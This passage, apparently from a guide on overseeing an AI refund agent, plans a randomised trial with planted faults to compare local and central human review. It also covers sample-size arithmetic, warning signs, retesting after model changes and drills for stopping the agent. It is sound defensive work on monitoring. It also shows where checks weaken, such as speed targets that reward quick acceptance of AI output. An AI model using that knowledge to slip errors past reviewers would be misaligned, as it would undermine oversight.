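Research on human oversight has consisted mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, according to Dhanorkar and colleagues. A company with enough teams could learn more by running its own trial.

The retailer would randomly choose 20 of its 40 teams to keep their own reviewers and have head office review the other 20. Each team would receive the same mix of planted faults. Both groups of reviewers should have the same time per case, the same data on screen and the same right to refuse a refund. If head office also got better software, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the software or from where the reviewers sat in the organization.

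Suppose one arrangement really catches 60 percent of faults and the other 75 percent. With too few planted faults, luck could hide the difference. Researchers commonly plan for 80 percent *power*, meaning that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. They also set a *5 percent level*, so that if there is no difference, the trial has only a 5 percent chance of appearing to find one. These two choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula, which Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give for comparing two proportions:

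Faults per arrangement = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

The formula treats every fault as a separate piece of evidence, but ten faults in one team are not fully separate, because the same careful or hurried reviewer may see all of them. The *intra-team correlation*, ρ, measures how alike results within a team are. At 0, two faults in one team are no more alike than two in different teams. At 1, each team catches either all its faults or none, so the second fault adds nothing to the first. If each team gets m faults, the retailer has to multiply the 150 by:

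1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That makes 285 faults per arrangement, or 29 teams with ten faults each. The retailer has only 20 teams per arrangement, so with ten faults per team, its chance of detecting the difference would be about 65 percent rather than 80 percent.

It can make up for this by planting 27 faults in each team, or 540 per arrangement. At one fault per team every second working day, the trial would take about 11 weeks. A company with 15 or fewer teams per arrangement couldn't reach 80 percent power however many faults it planted, because each extra fault in the same team adds less information than the last. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes the same difficulty in a planned trial with 40 teams of midwives. A smaller company could have every team try both arrangements, with half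 the teams starting on each, and compare each team with itself, but people may carry over what they learned in the first half.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and planting faults for a few weeks beforehand would give the retailer a better estimate. If four people at head office review the work of all 20 teams, the result also depends heavily on those four, and the trial is much smaller than it looks. Using more reviewers and rotating them among the teams would help.

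To decide which arrangement is better, the retailer still has to put both catch rates and the cost of checking into its loss formula, because a higher catch rate alone isn't enough. Planted faults also can't measure prevention, because better instructions for the agent won't stop somebody from planting them. Prevention may be the main advantage of local control, so the trial should also track real faults, using a random sample from both groups. To test whether anyone recognizes a shared fault, the retailer could plant the same one in five teams in a single week and measure how long somebody takes to connect the cases.

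### Signs that a control sits at the wrong level

Between tests, everyday work gives some clues:

- *The same fault keeps returning in several teams.* Each team is probably correcting results whose common cause it can't reach, so the repair belongs higher up. The teams may also simply not be reading each other's log entries, which is cheaper to fix.
- *Central staff keep asking the local team what a case means.* If they have to ask about 30 cases in every 100, the local team is doing much of the review already, and the customer is waiting for a phone call. That control should probably move down.
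- *Local staff correct results without reporting them.* They may have found that reporting takes longer than the correction and changes nothing, or they may fear blame. The retailer can detect this by comparing what the agent proposed with what the company finally paid.

If clerks correct the AI system's errors without reporting them, that is also a reason to check their productivity targets. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly, and a clerk with such a target has little time to write a report. Moving oversight to another level of the organization won't help if the new reviewers have the same target.

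### When to repeat the test

Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model, its supplier or its fine-tuning changes. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether this is necessary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach the same reliability. After changing models, the retailer should also collect new faults, because the new model may no longer make the mistakes in the old test.

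Changes to the agent's tools or shared instructions, or to the reviewers' caseload, are equally good reasons to repeat the test. Some testing should continue even when nothing has changed, since reviewers can lose skill or get used to the planted cases. At the European airport, average scores rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images. Planting a few new faults every week would reveal a decline sooner than running one large test a year.

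Stopping the agent needs its own rehearsal. Ghanem suggests using a drill to time how long it takes to stop the agent. The retailer could hold the drill without warning, first on a quiet afternoon and then at night.
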